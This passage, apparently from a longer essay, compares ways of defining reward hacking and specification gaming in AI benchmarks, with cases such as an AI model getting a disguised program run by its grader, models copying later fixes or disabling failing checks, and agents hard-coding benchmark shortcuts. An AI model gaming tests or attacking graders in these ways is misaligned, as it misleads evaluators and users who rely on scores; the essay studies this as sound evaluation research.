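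Lists can also contradict each other. Gui counts reproducing a fix remembered from training as honest work, because the model had the knowledge before the run began. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), a study of three open models, counts the use of training memory as an exploit. Both choices are defensible. Someone testing whether a model will search places it shouldn't can ignore what it remembers, but someone testing whether it can work out a repair has to take memory into account.

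A graded score might suit borderline cases better. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents repair live computer services that have broken down. An AI judge gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A run scoring at least 0.3 counts as an attempt at reward hacking, and one scoring at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, such as deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting repair. An exploit is successful if the run also passes the benchmark's checks.

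The team had four AI models judge the runs. On the 2,272 runs that all four scored, they gave very different totals:

| Judge | Runs flagged at either level | Runs flagged as exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Opus 5.5 and Astra ranked the runs similarly by suspicion, with a correlation of 0.85, but they put only 51% of the runs in the same category. They differed on how suspicious a run had to be to count as hacking. Setting a threshold of 0.3 doesn't resolve that disagreement, because someone still has to decide which runs deserve a 0.3. Fu and colleagues used Astra for their main results but caution that the comparison doesn't show which judge is most accurate.

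Some acts don't need such fine judgment, and lists work best for these. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 sent a disguised program to the part of the system that graded its work and got it to run there. The team had left out some of the submission criteria, but no plausible repair job includes attacking the grader.

### Comparison with ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* defines hacking statistically, by a system's results instead of its particular acts. Under this definition, a system is hacking if optimizing the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. The proxy must also be correlated with the true reward under the base policy, which excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. For example, a system trained on the exact opposite of the true reward will do badly, but this doesn't count as hacking.

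One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the total commuting time with a minus sign. Suppose that ordinary driving produces four situations equally often (the numbers are invented, and use the average commute for simplicity):

| Traffic | Average speed (proxy) | Average commute | True reward |
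|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed | 20 km/h | 60 minutes | −60 |
| Heavy | 30 km/h | 45 minutes | −45 |
| Moderate | 40 km/h | 40 minutes | −40 |
| Light | 50 km/h | 35 minutes | −35 |

The mean speed is 35 km/h and the mean true reward is −45. To find the correlation, we multiply each situation's two deviations from these means and add the results:

> (−15)(−15) + (−5)(0) + (5)(5) + (15)(10) = 400.

The squared deviations add up to 500 for speed and 350 for the true reward. Dividing 400 by √(500 × 350), which is about 418, gives a correlation of about 0.96. Speed is therefore a very good proxy as long as people drive normally.

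In the simulation, the self-driving cars learned to block the ramps onto the highway. Suppose this raises the average speed to 60 km/h but also raises the average commute to 90 minutes, because other drivers are stuck on the ramps. The true reward is now −90, which is worse than −45, so we can tell without asking the designer that the cars are hacking the proxy.

Someone had to choose the true reward and the base policy, and either choice can reverse the classification. If a highway operator cares only about cars already on the highway, and their commute falls to 30 minutes, the true reward rises to −30 and the cars aren't hacking. They also aren't hacking if the base policy is driving in a gridlocked city where the average commute is 100 minutes, provided speed is still a correlated proxy there. Someone may also want to set a minimum correlation, since the definition accepts any value above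 zero.

*Correlated Proxies* describes the true reward as the one "underlying the system designer's intent". The paper's chatbot experiment shows how hard it is to replace the designer. The team used a small model's ratings as the proxy and a larger model's ratings as the true reward. They didn't train a chatbot on the larger model's ratings, because they had found that a chatbot could hack those too. If those ratings were the true reward, a high rating could not be a hack, so the team must have been judging the answers by some other standard.

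The definition also misses exploits that do little damage. If the cars used the same trick but blocked only one minor ramp, and the average commute was 44 minutes, they would still beat the base policy. And because the definition applies to policies, it can't classify a single solution without information about how the system generally behaves.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to manage without knowing the true reward. They consider every reward function that has a chosen correlation *r* with the proxy, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Let *g* be the system's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how far its situations and actions depart from those of the base policy. They prove that its gain in true reward, also in standard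 deviations, is at least

> *r g* − √(1 − *r*²) √(χ² − *g*²).

For example, let *g* be 1 and χ² be 2, so that the last square root is 1. If *r* is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46. If *r* is 0.6, the bound is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same policy might be worse than the base policy. The guarantee depends on *r*, a correlation that nobody can measure because the true reward is hidden. Liu and colleagues treat *r* as a setting for the developer to choose.

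The guarantee also requires that the system never does anything the base policy never does, because the true reward for such behaviour could be anything. The method helps keep a system close to familiar behaviour, but it can't distinguish a brilliant strategy from an exploit when both are completely new.

### The public purpose of a score

People other than the designer often rely on a score. Suppose a learner driver passes her test by memorizing the route. The examiner may be content, but her licence misleads other road users, who rely on it as a sign that she can drive elsewhere. One could define gaming in the same way:

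> A solution games a specification if and only if it scores well by exploiting a gap in the specification and thereby misleads people who reasonably rely on the score.

This *public-purpose standard* applies whatever the specification's author says about the solution. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leaves room for a similar standard by defining cheating to include shortcuts that a task "was not meant to, or should not, permit". The words "was not meant to" refer to somebody's intentions, but "should not" can also cover a shortcut that the author wrongly intended to permit.

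*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, provides the best support for the standard. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They define it this way because people use the scores to decide whether to adopt a model.

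CAISI applies this by considering the real-world setting that a test imitates. A programmer fixing a bug can't copy a fix that hasn't been written yet, so an agent that copies the fix from a later version of the program hasn't shown how well it would do at work. OpenAI's o3 did this, explaining that it was downloading the fix for "a lesson". OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it disabled the check instead. A software maintainer who knows nothing about the benchmark's designer can still see that this repair is worthless.

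But the words "intended to measure" make the classification depend on the designer again, and NIST's *Background* explicitly appeals to "the evaluator's intent". A defender of the public-purpose standard can reply that only the published intent counts. If an author presents her benchmark as a test of problem-solving, readers will use its scores that way, so she can't later excuse copied fixes just because her favourite model copied them. This reply seems right, and the standard gives her much less control than a definition that depends on her verdict about each solution.

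A more serious difficulty is that people may use the same score for different purposes. In CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a particular known weakness, for instance to make it stop responding. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it was overwhelmed. A score earned this way misleads someone who wants to know whether the model can exploit software flaws, but not someone who only wants to know whether it can make a server stop responding. CVE-Bench's stated task fits the first use. If a benchmark's description fit both uses, the case would be undecided.

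A score can also mislead people when nobody has gamed anything. On the 21 OWE-Bench tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare visible and hidden cases, the agents' work scored on average 18 points higher on the visible ones. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. Some of these agents had just tested too little. The standard excludes their work because it requires a solution to exploit a gap, but somebody then has to distinguish exploiting a gap from careless engineering, as the OWE-Bench auditors did.

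### One program, three definitions

One OWE-Bench task shows how narrow that distinction can be. The agents had to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. In seven runs, Google's Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded fast routes for particular public functions. The auditors counted all seven runs as exploit attempts, although all failed the hidden checks. GPT-6.1 Sol also built shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs instead of the whole language, but Cole and colleagues list this among the ordinary reasons for failure.

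To compare the three definitions, suppose a company scores an agent's work only by how fast the practice programs run. An engineer's improvements typically make these programs 20% faster and other programs 15% faster. The agent adds shortcuts that detect the practice programs, which makes those programs 60% faster but other programs only 2% faster.

OWE-Bench's rules count this as an exploit attempt if the commands show that the agent was pursuing the score rather than a faster language. Gui's list doesn't cover it, because the agent never looked for a later version or searched outside its workspace.

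To apply the statistical definition, let the true reward be the speed-up on other programs, and assume that it is correlated with the score in engineers' normal work. The agent is hacking if the base policy is that of the typical engineer, whose 15% speed-up exceeds the agent's 2%, but not if it is that of a novice who manages only 1%.

Under the public-purpose standard, the agent gamed the score if the company advertises the result as a faster version of MicroPython, because buyers will expect their own programs to speed up. If the company instead sells and advertises a device that runs only the practice programs, the shortcuts mislead nobody and are good engineering. The statistical definition gives the same result if the true reward is the speed of those programs. Both classifications depend on what the software is for. The company may have decided that purpose, but it can't hide it from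 customers and then change it when convenient.

### Mistaken and self-serving designers

The three approaches have different strengths and weaknesses:

| | List of forbidden acts | Comparison with a base policy | Public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes it settles best | Whether a clearly described act broke a rule | Whether optimization made results worse than ordinary behaviour | Whether an author may excuse a solution that misleads others |
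| Cases it misses | Exploits that nobody listed | Exploits that still beat the base policy | Private tasks on whose scores nobody else relies |
| Mistaken designer | Can't misjudge a solution once the list is fixed, but may write a bad list | Can supply the wrong true reward | Can't overrule better-informed users of the score |
| Self-serving designer | Can leave convenient acts off the list | Can choose a narrow true reward or a poor base policy | Can describe the purpose too narrowly, but only in public |

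The roboticist who needlessly rejects askew stacks is an example of a mistaken designer. A sensible list of forbidden behaviors would not include askew stacks, so it clears the arm of specification gaming. A statistical definition clears the arm if the true reward is the next machine's success at picking up stacks, but not if the roboticist insists on a reward for neatness. If the people who run that machine rely on the arm's score, the public-purpose standard also clears the arm, because they get stacks they can use. If only the roboticist uses the score, the standard provides no independent check on her.

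The public-purpose standard is most useful when the designer may approve of the gaming, as in the Volkswagen case. Drivers and regulators relied on the emissions test as evidence of what the cars emitted on the road, so Volkswagen's software gamed the test even if its managers approved. A list of prohibited behaviors would also have ruled out the software, provided that someone outside the company wrote the list and it banned behaving differently during a test.

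None of the three easily classifies the vending-machine cartel that pleased its owner as specification gaming. She won't put price-fixing on her own list of forbidden acts. If the true reward is profit, the cartel scores higher than an honest business. Her customers don't rely on her bank balance as a measure of anything, so it can't mislead them. An outsider could add a ban on price-fixing, or subtract the customers' losses from the true reward, but would then be judging the harm the cartel does rather than a gap in the owner's instructions.
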